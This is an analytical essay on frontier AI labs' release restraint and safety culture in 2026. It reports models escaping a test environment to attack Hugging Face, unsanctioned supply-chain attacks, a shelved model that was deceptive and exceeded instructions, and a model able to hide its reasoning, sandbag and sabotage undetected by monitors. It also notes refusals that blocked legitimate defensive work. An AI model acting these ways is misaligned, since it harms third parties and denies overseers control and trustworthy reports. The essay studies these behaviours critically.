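OpenAI's next delay followed an attack by its own models. During a test of exploit-writing in July, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not find out until a week later, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*. The company shut down the unreleased model and paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of the training for Astra, a model that had not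 been involved in the attack.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, a conclusion it had come to the night before. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that no leading lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over its hacking capabilities. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

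OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so the company was following a rule it had written in advance. It applied the rule before it had proof that the model was Critical, and it said so publicly just after Anthropic's warnings had helped prompt government action against Anthropic. But an attack on another company had exposed weak security at OpenAI, and even a lab that cared mainly about its reputation would have wanted to fix this weakness before launching a stronger model.

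After more tests, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first, on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but it might have seen the answers during training, so OpenAI wrote a new test using 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did much better on it than Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

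An outside assessment was slightly less alarming. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra passed all of Irregular's individual tests of network attacks and of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for Sol. Astra was about as good as Sol at evading detection (52% against 51%), and it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Irregular and OpenAI may have meant different things by "hardened", but OpenAI could have used results like these to argue against the Critical label if it had wanted to avoid it.

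### What OpenAI changed before the launch

Some of the new protections were meant to stop criminals. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more firmly, and it refused 91.5% of requests in tests that used jailbreaks to seek help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. But attackers can try again. If each attempt were independent, five tries would get past Astra's refusals at least once about 36% of the time, and past Sol's about 93% of the time. These figures cover only the models' refusals. OpenAI also had other defences, including filters outside the model and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts.

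Other protections were meant to stop the model itself. OpenAI isolated its training systems more thoroughly and set up monitors that read the model's reasoning and halt unauthorised actions. It used such monitors on both its staff's work and its customers'. It restarted the largest suspended training run, for a future version of Astra, on 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experiments in September. Pausing training slows a lab's future progress, and because customers can't see the pause, it is less useful as publicity than a delayed launch. However, outsiders have only OpenAI's own account of how much it paused.

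OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the public warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that it went first to a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak security programme. A day later ChatGPT Plus subscribers got access, but only in OpenAI's tools for longer tasks and for programming, according to Notebookcheck. By the following week developers could build on it too, as OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* announced.

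OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, including the US government and operators of critical infrastructure. It planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, one of two tiers for approved defenders that it had introduced on 10 August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Forlini notes that the company saw defensive security sales as a critical source of revenue. As with Glasswing, those the lab trusted with the dangerous version were also valuable customers.

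Strong refusals also hindered defenders. After the July break-in, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models in its response, but they refused, so it used an open Chinese model instead. OpenAI warned that Astra, too, might block legitimate defensive work.

### Misuse and the model's own conduct

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of what criminals might do with it. By September OpenAI was also worried that Astra might do harm even when its user had no bad intentions. These dangers need different remedies, because checking passports and business accounts keeps a powerful model away from criminals but doesn't stop it from attacking a third party while working for a legitimate user, such as a hospital.

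The marginal-risk argument is also weaker when the problem is the model's own behavior. If a rival's model sometimes attacks strangers unprompted, releasing a second model that does the same leads to more attacks.

OpenAI reported that Astra behaved better than Sol. The company built tests from the hardest tasks in the exercise that had led to the Hugging Face attack, and gave each model the chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to break in in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

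Labs watch for misconduct partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts. In the same launch documents, OpenAI reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling those notes and less likely to put anything incriminating in them. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected and could sometimes commit sabotage undetected. The absence of observed misconduct is less reassuring if the model has become harder to monitor. On 9 September, OpenAI amended the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

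On 28 September Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the real target relies on. After the last failure, OpenAI had trained Astra to respect limits and had modelled its test on that failure, so Astra's perfect score may not have carried over to other opportunities to break them.

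The institute made its comparison with OpenAI's older models, not with Anthropic's models, which also had problems. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute had documented 19 actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, the institute published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack during one of its tests. Although the two labs made different release decisions, neither had a model that reliably followed its instructions.

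### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day of the institute's report about Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception. It also did more than people had asked without checking with them, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026).

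OpenAI held back solely because of the model's conduct. Limiting access to vetted customers would not have solved that problem, and OpenAI did not create such a group. It cancelled a finished model, a bigger step than delaying one, within weeks of Astra's success with businesses.

But OpenAI also had some commercial reasons to cancel the launch. Businesses don't want software that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so a careful company with no concern for the wider public might have made the same decision. OpenAI's existing Astra was already attracting customers, so the company had less to lose by waiting. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it, whereas in August it had announced a delay itself. Without the leak, outsiders might have learned of the cancellation later or not at all.

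OpenAI continued the Astra line after the cancellation, and by early December a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was its strongest public model. OpenAI both set the standard that GPT-6.1 failed to meet and judged whether its successor met it.

### Launches after the call for a slowdown

Anthropic was now under pressure to respond to a rival. On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman supported him. A week later, Reuters' *Anthropic mulls releasing new AI model* (2026) cited anonymous sources in reporting that Anthropic was considering a launch to counter Astra's momentum. Anthropic declined to comment.

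Anthropic was under commercial pressure. Astra accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by Ramp, an expenses company, against about 8% for Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, which routes developers' requests to different models, users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years. Anthropic still had higher overall revenue, at more than $65 billion a year in July compared with OpenAI's $40 billion. But it was preparing to sell shares to the public, while Altman had just ruled out doing so in 2026, and some investors were reconsidering whether Anthropic would keep its lead. One source said the company was also assessing the new model's safety as part of the decision.

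On 22 September, Anthropic and OpenAI released models within hours of each other. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which are cheaper models related to Astra. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) described the releases as part of a price war. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 performed as well as its flagship, Fable 5.1, and cost about 40% less to run than the previous Opus.

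Neither launch clearly went against what the leaders had said. Amodei had asked for slower improvement in capabilities, and these models made existing abilities cheaper without extending them much. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the stronger class of safeguards previously reserved for Fable 5.1, and said it had put the model through its most rigorous alignment testing so far, with outside evaluators. But a lower price lets more people use a capable model, which raises the risk of misuse even when the model can do nothing new. If Reuters' sources were right, Anthropic was also planning its response to a competitor within about a week of asking the industry to slow down.

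### What remains of the April contrast

In April Anthropic looked more cautious than OpenAI. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) noted in September that OpenAI's launch resembled Anthropic's handling of Mythos. By then OpenAI had slowed its own model, told officials about it before they asked, and limited its most dangerous abilities to selected defenders. Anthropic had resisted a request to withdraw a model in June, and in September it was reportedly considering a launch to win back customers.

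One explanation is that a lab holds back when its model is clearly ahead. Anthropic probably had the most dangerous model in April, and OpenAI said in September that Astra surpassed Anthropic's best. A lab with a lead has more reason to be cautious, because the ability is new to the world. It also loses fewer customers by waiting, because they have no better model to switch to. OpenAI's behaviour with Sol fits this pattern, since Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview on exploit development and OpenAI wanted to sell it at once. Fable 5 fits less well, because Anthropic probably still had the lead when it released the model.

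The two labs also held back in different ways. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from ordinary customers but let its own staff use it. OpenAI let subscribers use Astra for most purposes within a day or so of launch, but had earlier stopped some of the training behind it. Anthropic did more to protect the public from misuse by customers, while OpenAI did more to protect it from a model still in development. OpenAI had learned from the Hugging Face attack that it needed this protection.

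In April, OpenAI had argued against waiting for a single threshold of danger, but in August it slowed down because a model might have crossed one. This wasn't a change of position, since the first version of its framework, in 2023, already included a Critical level for cybersecurity. No earlier model had come close enough to that level to test whether OpenAI would follow its own rule. Anthropic still had no equivalent rule for hacking when it paused the general release of its new advanced models on 30 November, again becoming the lab that held more back.

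## How much of the difference safety culture explains

Safety culture explains the conduct of the least careful developers better than it explains the differences between the leading ones. xAI more than once neglected precautions it could easily have taken. Anthropic and OpenAI switched places as the more cautious of the two during 2026, and commercial position, written rules and a recent accident explain that switch at least as well as culture does.

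The table rates how well each explanation fits each split. "Strong" means someone who knew only that fact about the labs would probably have guessed which one held back. "Partial" means the fact made the split more likely, "weak" means it had little bearing on the split, and "reversed" means it suggested the wrong lab. The ratings are judgements, and a well-informed reader could rate several of them one step higher or lower.

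| | GPT-2, 2019 | Images, 2022 | Voices, 2023–26 | Biology, 2025 | Grok images, 2026 | Cyber, spring 2026 | Cyber, later 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back more | OpenAI | OpenAI, Google | OpenAI | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Held back less | Brown students, Salesforce | Stability AI | ElevenLabs | xAI | xAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Culture | Partial | Weak | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial | Partial |
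| Commercial position | Partial | Strong | Strong | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Quality of safeguards | Weak | Reversed | Reversed | Weak | Weak | Partial | Strong |
| Computing capacity | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak |
| Reversibility | Weak | Reversed | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| The lab's own rules | Weak | Weak | Weak | Partial | Weak | Weak | Strong |
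| Government | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Partial |

Safety culture best explains the difference when a precaution would have taken little work. xAI launched Grok 4 without publishing a safety report, and competition can hardly explain skipping a few days' work. Commercial position is the better explanation when the labs' businesses differed most, as with voice cloning, because ElevenLabs depended on selling cloned voices and OpenAI did not.

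OpenAI had stronger protections than its rivals for image generation in 2022 and for voice generation, yet it released less in both cases. If weak safeguards caused restraint, the labs with the weakest ones would have waited longest instead. OpenAI's good filters and slow releases probably had a common cause, either a concern for safety or a well-known company's fear of bad publicity.

Stability AI published the weights of its image model, which it could not take back, while OpenAI kept a waitlist for DALL-E 2, which it could have switched off at any time. Reversibility does not explain this difference, since it should also have made Stability AI the more careful lab. It does help to explain why OpenAI treated two of its own products differently, because the danger of an irreversible step influenced its decision to delay gpt-oss.

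The table leaves out the models' abilities. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was probably more dangerous than OpenAI's models in spring 2026, so part of that split would have occurred even between two identical companies.

### What one act of restraint is worth

Some illustrative numbers show how far an act of restraint should raise an outsider's opinion of a lab's culture.

Suppose a cautious lab would restrict a certain model with probability 0.6, and an ordinary lab in the same commercial position would do so with probability 0.4. An observer who starts at even odds and then sees a lab restrict the model should put the odds that the lab is cautious at 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 60%.

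Now suppose that restraint is expensive and the lab keeps it up after a rival has launched. Even a cautious lab might do this with a probability of only 0.3, but the probability for an ordinary lab would be 0.05. A cautious lab is therefore six times as likely to do it, and the observer's confidence that the lab is cautious rises from 50% to about 86%.

| What the observer sees | Probability if cautious | Probability if ordinary | Ratio | Confidence that the lab is cautious, starting from 50% |
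|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap restraint | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Costly restraint that outlasts a rival's launch | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 86% |
| A chance for such restraint, not taken | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 42% |
| Costly restraint just after a public accident | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |

When a lab passes up a chance for costly restraint, that is only weak evidence against its safety culture, because most cautious labs would have done the same. Costly restraint can also be weak evidence of a good safety culture. Almost any company would slow down for a while after an embarrassing accident, so an observer learns no more from that delay than from a cheap one.

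Five acts of restraint that each required little sacrifice would raise the observer's confidence to 88% if they were independent. But a company that had nothing to sell on one occasion may also have had nothing to sell on the next, in which case the later acts add little to the evidence from the first.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and voice cloning belongs in the top row of the table, as does Google's decision not to release Imagen. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview falls somewhere between the top two rows, because nobody outside the company knows how much revenue it gave up.

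### Whether the same lab acts alike across cases

OpenAI has been cautious in some cases and permissive in others. It held back GPT-2 and has tightly controlled voice cloning since 2024. But it dropped the DALL-E 2 waitlist five weeks after Stable Diffusion came out, and in April 2026 it opened its cyber models more widely than Anthropic did. Four months later it slowed down Astra. Anthropic became less cautious that year, withholding Mythos Preview in April but selling Fable 5 in June against the wishes of officials. Microsoft kept one voice-cloning model private and published another. xAI has been the most consistent of the four labs, but its decisions have been careless.

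This counts against the idea that each company has a fixed character. A defender of the idea can answer that cultures change as people come and go. Gizmodo has joked about how often OpenAI's safety leaders leave. Jan Leike, who led a team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people, left in May 2024, and the team dissolved. Miles Brundage, who led work on readiness for very advanced AI, left that October. Andrea Vallone, the head of safety research on mental health, left about a year later. A team called Mission Alignment, apparently the successor to Leike's, disbanded in February 2026.

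If those people had been the source of OpenAI's caution, the company should have become less careful after they left. Its wide release of cyber models in April 2026 fits that prediction, but its two most striking acts of restraint, slowing Astra and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, came even later. Some of the earlier caution may have remained in the company's written procedures. OpenAI wrote its Critical threshold for hacking in 2023, when Leike and Brundage still worked there, and the threshold applied in 2026 whether or not its supporters were still at the company.

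### Whether it holds back when that is expensive

OpenAI said the new security standards that slowed its work in August 2026 had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August, after a two-week pause in some of its training, a significant number of Astra's workloads were still waiting for more secure systems.

The new monitoring was a continuing expense, which OpenAI estimated at about 20% more computing for the work it covered. A company short of chips gives up more by doing this than by using a waitlist. If an alarm indicates that a model may have crossed an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false. Otherwise, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

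But all this followed the attack on Hugging Face, so the decision belongs in the bottom row of the table of probabilities. OpenAI had just learned that its models could escape, and an ordinary company would probably have paused to repair the damage. The breadth of the response is better evidence of OpenAI's safety culture than the pause, because the extra monitoring also covered models that had played no part in the attack, including Astra.

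Outside pressure also makes it harder to attribute the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra to safety culture. OpenAI confirmed the decision a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). NPR described the decision as a delay, while Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had abandoned the launch. A delay would cost OpenAI less because it could still sell the model later.

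Anthropic's most clearly expensive refusal was over military use rather than a release. It would not give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude, and it lost the contract. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment from a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, mentions that loss, but its reviewers still criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab. Asked about Claude's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used it, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's limits because a person had made the final decision. Anthropic gave up money to defend its limits, but those limits still allowed a good deal of dangerous use, and the company could not see all of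 it.

### Whether it follows its rules when they bind

OpenAI did what its framework required when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Its earlier record is worse. In late 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he soon returned. By then the board had discovered a breach of the protocols of the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. The article also says Altman seemed to be trying to get around safety processes to save time.

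Anthropic's rules have rarely constrained it, partly because it has changed them. It exempted some insiders from its security standard shortly before it had to meet that standard in 2025, and in February 2026 it dropped its earlier promise to pause. Its rules had no threshold for hacking, so the restriction on Mythos Preview shows how the company acts when no rule applies, but it can't show whether the company follows its rules.

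A lab can avoid breaking a safety rule by amending it first, so amendments count as evidence alongside breaches. None of the large American labs does well by that measure. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the promise depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. The reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, so its rules could not constrain releases.

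All four companies loosened the same kind of safety promise, the kind that could make them lose a lead. Some of these changes may have corrected badly designed precautions, since the first policies were written for models that did not yet exist. But if the companies had only been correcting mistakes, at least one of them would probably have made such a promise stricter.

### What graders and insiders report

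The institute's index is a check on the release record. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, news reports and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. The table shows five of the nine.

| | Overall grade, July 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) | Previous grade, winter 2025 | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B |
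| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | D+ |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |

The index grades match the release record in placing xAI well behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and those two close together. The gap in grades between OpenAI and xAI is more than four times the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. The grades match the record less closely on the order of the top two, since Anthropic has the higher grade but OpenAI held back more in August and September. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the Fable 5 dispute or the Astra slowdown.

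The grades are also not fully independent of the releases, because the experts read many of the same safety reports and frameworks that companies publish to justify their launches. A company that publishes more gives the experts more to reward. The institute warns that its focus on documents "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture".

Meta's case shows why the warning is needed. The reviewers thought its whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. Staff who see this happen will learn more from it than from the policy.

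Employees have complained of similar pressure elsewhere. In 2024, 11 current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they gave few details of the recklessness they alleged. That weakens the letter as evidence of particular failures but hardly affects the complaint about secrecy, since people bound by such agreements can't easily give details.

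Leike had been more direct when he resigned that May, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). More than two years later, David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left with much the same complaint. He told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

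The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises an essay Robinson published in The Atlantic on 3 October. He argued that OpenAI moves from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care, and that new rules and laws alone would not be enough. He wanted labs to work like nuclear plants and busy airports, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

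Robinson criticized OpenAI for trusting itself to solve problems as they appear. That criticism is consistent with OpenAI's decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company confirmed less than a week before his essay appeared. OpenAI withdrew the launch after tests had gone badly, and it tightened its security after its models had attacked someone. A company can respond well to each failure and still have the culture Robinson described. His best evidence is the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI took a week to discover.

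Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September is harder to use as evidence. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, which is good evidence that he was sincere. But he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He expected that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

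The incentive Coxon described acts on both companies, so his account gives no reason to expect Anthropic and OpenAI to behave differently. He also thought Anthropic's staff were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pushing ahead. If he is right, a strong belief that AI is dangerous can make a lab move faster as well as more carefully.

The replies from Anthropic were unusual. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, publicly called Coxon correct and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Staff who can publicly endorse a departing critic and keep their jobs can probably also report problems to their managers.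 This is consistent with the index, which gave Anthropic its best governance grade. But candour is only part of a safety culture, and Anthropic went on building the models that worried Coxon.

Resignations are a biased sample. People who are content with their company's safety work rarely resign over it, and a lab that recruits many people worried about AI will produce more public departures than a lab that recruits none. So the lack of a famous safety resignation at another company doesn't count in its favor. Robinson's testimony counts for more than Coxon's because he wrote the reports that OpenAI relied on for its launches, and because he makes the same complaint as Leike.

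### The case that culture matters

Several decisions are hard to explain without considering what people at the lab believed. No rule, law or customer required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. Resemble AI depended on synthetic voices as much as ElevenLabs did, but tried to make users record audio live. In January 2026 Grok made degrading pictures from prompts that three rival systems refused, although methods for refusing such prompts were well known. Labs in similar positions with similar tools behaved differently, and the most obvious remaining cause is the people in charge.

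The beliefs of Anthropic's founders also explain conduct that otherwise looks inconsistent. According to *Two Anthropics*, they thought powerful AI would arrive whether or not careful labs were among the leaders, so careful labs had to be among them. They also expected that competing on safety would push rivals to raise their own standards. A company with these beliefs will build dangerous models quickly, sell them to pay for the next ones, and sometimes hold one back as an example, all of which Anthropic has done.

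The founders' belief that staying in front is itself a safety measure can justify almost any release, including one that wins back customers. It therefore doesn't explain why the company withheld Mythos Preview but sold Fable 5, because it doesn't predict when the company will do which.

OpenAI argued in its cybersecurity plan that advanced hacking ability was unlikely to stay within a few American labs for long, so trusted defenders across society should have the tools early. A lab that expects a capability to spread within months will see less reason to withhold it. Some of the April split that looks like a difference in values was therefore probably a disagreement about how much time defenders had.

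Culture also matters because only a few people make the final decision, and their priorities determine the outcome where the rules leave them a choice. OpenAI lets its leaders overrule their safety advisers, a power that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers want removed. The same reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a launch without the executives' agreement. Anthropic leaves most such judgements to its chief executive and one designated officer.

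The attempt to remove Altman suggests that culture would still be necessary under a stronger governance structure. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss him and used it. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had told three board members that Altman was not the person who should have "the finger on the button". Altman was back within days because most of the staff and the main investor would not accept the decision. A veto on a launch would likewise work only if the engineers, managers and investors who lose by it were willing to obey.

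### The case that culture is a label for incentives

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, makes the best argument on the other side, and he does so without accusing anyone of lying. The leading labs spend tens of billions of dollars on models that competitors then imitate and give away. To earn that money back, he argues, a lab has to own the product that customers use all day, so that they can't easily switch. It also needs records of real work to train better models, and it benefits if nobody else can build a model as good.

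Thompson then shows how often Anthropic's safety measures serve these needs. With Fable 5, for example, Anthropic began storing customers' data for 30 days, which ended an earlier promise to some businesses not to keep any. Anthropic said it would not train on the data, but Thompson doubts that this will last, because the data is so valuable. He also expects Anthropic to restrict direct access to its models, sell more finished products instead, and cite safety as the reason.

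Thompson's most telling example is Anthropic's announcement, at the launch of Fable 5, that the model would secretly give worse help to people developing advanced language models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and said it did not want to speed up developers who might lack adequate safeguards. It soon retreated, and decided to send such requests to a weaker model and tell users. In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, Thompson saw the original policy as "a hard-nosed but understandable business decision to cut off would-be competitors", while the company's supporters saw it as a regrettable safety measure.

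Thompson thinks Anthropic's people sincerely believe in their safety reasons. He compares the company to Apple, which presents its self-serving decisions as good for users, and is often right. At Anthropic, he argues, the mission attracts researchers, the researchers build strong models, and the policies that follow from the mission happen to suit the business. He describes OpenAI as a research lab "at war with itself" after ChatGPT accidentally made it a consumer company, and says it lost many of its best people to Anthropic.

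This argument is stronger than the charge of fear-based marketing because proving that the labs are sincere would not refute it. Investors and customers reward companies whose beliefs are profitable. A lab whose founders sincerely believed in never releasing anything would have no revenue, and few people would have heard of it. Market selection would therefore produce a close match between the surviving labs' convictions and their commercial interests, even if nobody had ever chosen a conviction for money.

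The argument explains particular decisions less well. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from customers who would have paid for it, and refusing the Pentagon lost the company a contract and led to a damaging official label. Thompson could reply that such sacrifices build the reputation that helps Anthropic recruit researchers, and no doubt they do. But if every loss counts as an investment in reputation, no decision could count against the theory. The reply also doesn't explain why xAI, which had the same opportunity to build a reputation for care, showed little interest in doing so.

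In April, Stratechery saw reason for cynicism about Anthropic's warnings, given the company's history, but added that the wolf does eventually come in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. A warning can be good for business and also true. Likewise, evidence that a lab profited from restraint does not show that it held back for profit. Showing that would require knowing what the lab would have done without the profit, and the leading labs have seldom had to make that choice in public.

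## Whether one lab's restraint survives a competitor's launch

When a competitor launches a capability that a lab has held back, the lab's customers can get it elsewhere, and the lab's restriction protects the public less than before. Six restrictions have clear enough dates to compare.

| What the lab held back | Start | Comparable release by a rival | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
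| OpenAI: the full GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 22 August 2019 | Ended fully after 264 days, 75 days after the rival's release |
| OpenAI: DALL-E 2 without a waitlist | 6 April 2022 | 22 August 2022 | Waitlist ended after 175 days, 37 days after the rival's release; filters stayed |
| OpenAI: voice cloning from a recording | 29 March 2024 | 23 January 2023 | Still limited to approved customers |
| OpenAI: the gpt-oss weights | July 2025 | 11 July 2025 | Ended fully in August 2025 |
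| Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | By 24 April 2026 | Became tiered access after 63 days, about 46 days after the rival's release |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | None before launch | Became tiered access after 27 days |

No lab lifted a restriction within days of a rival's release. The restrictions on voice cloning, Mythos Preview and Astra became tiered access, with the lab in each case selling most of the product and reserving the riskiest ability for vetted customers. But five of the six decisions were OpenAI's, so the pattern may partly reflect one company's habits.

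Tiers probably last longer than waitlists because, like the biology filters, they turn away only people who want the dangerous part. They also help a company that has to please both investors and governments. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described both labs as trying to convince investors that they were growing fast and governments that their models were not too dangerous.

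### Why the restrictions ended

To judge why a lab ended a restriction, readers can check whether it named a condition for release, published results that met it, and kept protections that its rival lacked. The dates can't show the reason, because a launch takes weeks to prepare whether the lab is answering a rival or finishing its safeguards.

OpenAI did best on these points with gpt-oss. It postponed the model just after a rival's launch, when it had the most reason to hurry, and then published the results of its own attempts to misuse the model. Rivals still influenced the result, since OpenAI's case for release rested partly on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of models already available. With GPT-2, OpenAI kept to its original schedule.

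DALL-E 2 is the most likely case of a rival speeding up a release, because OpenAI gave its vaguest account of its safeguards when competition was strongest. Better safeguards and competition probably both contributed to Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5. Nothing on the market matched Astra before its launch, so a lost lead can't explain that release.

OpenAI has kept its limits on voice cloning longest, and it announced them when rivals were already selling the product. A lab that holds back after its rivals have launched has already accepted the competitive loss, so another launch changes little. But if a lab holds back because only it has an ability, a rival can remove that reason at any time by releasing its own version.

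### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition can lead AI developers to take fewer precautions. The paper is about a race to build the first very powerful AI, but the same reasoning applies to a lab deciding whether to delay a launch.

In their model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

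Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers each get 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same *s*, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases that the team would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

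*s* × *e* ÷ μ = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

This is a Nash equilibrium, a point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Armstrong and his colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
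|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In these examples, more competitors and more enmity raise the risk. A larger μ lowers it, because skill then matters more and skimping on safety gains less. But adding teams makes the race safer if μ is large and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks.

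"Racing to the Precipice" models an AI race and finds that the risk is lowest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, choosing a safety level equal to that lead divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. The labs acted somewhat like this in 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI held back models that were clearly ahead. Public test results show each lab how close its rivals are, which in this model can encourage risk-taking, but outsiders need the same results to check the labs' claims.

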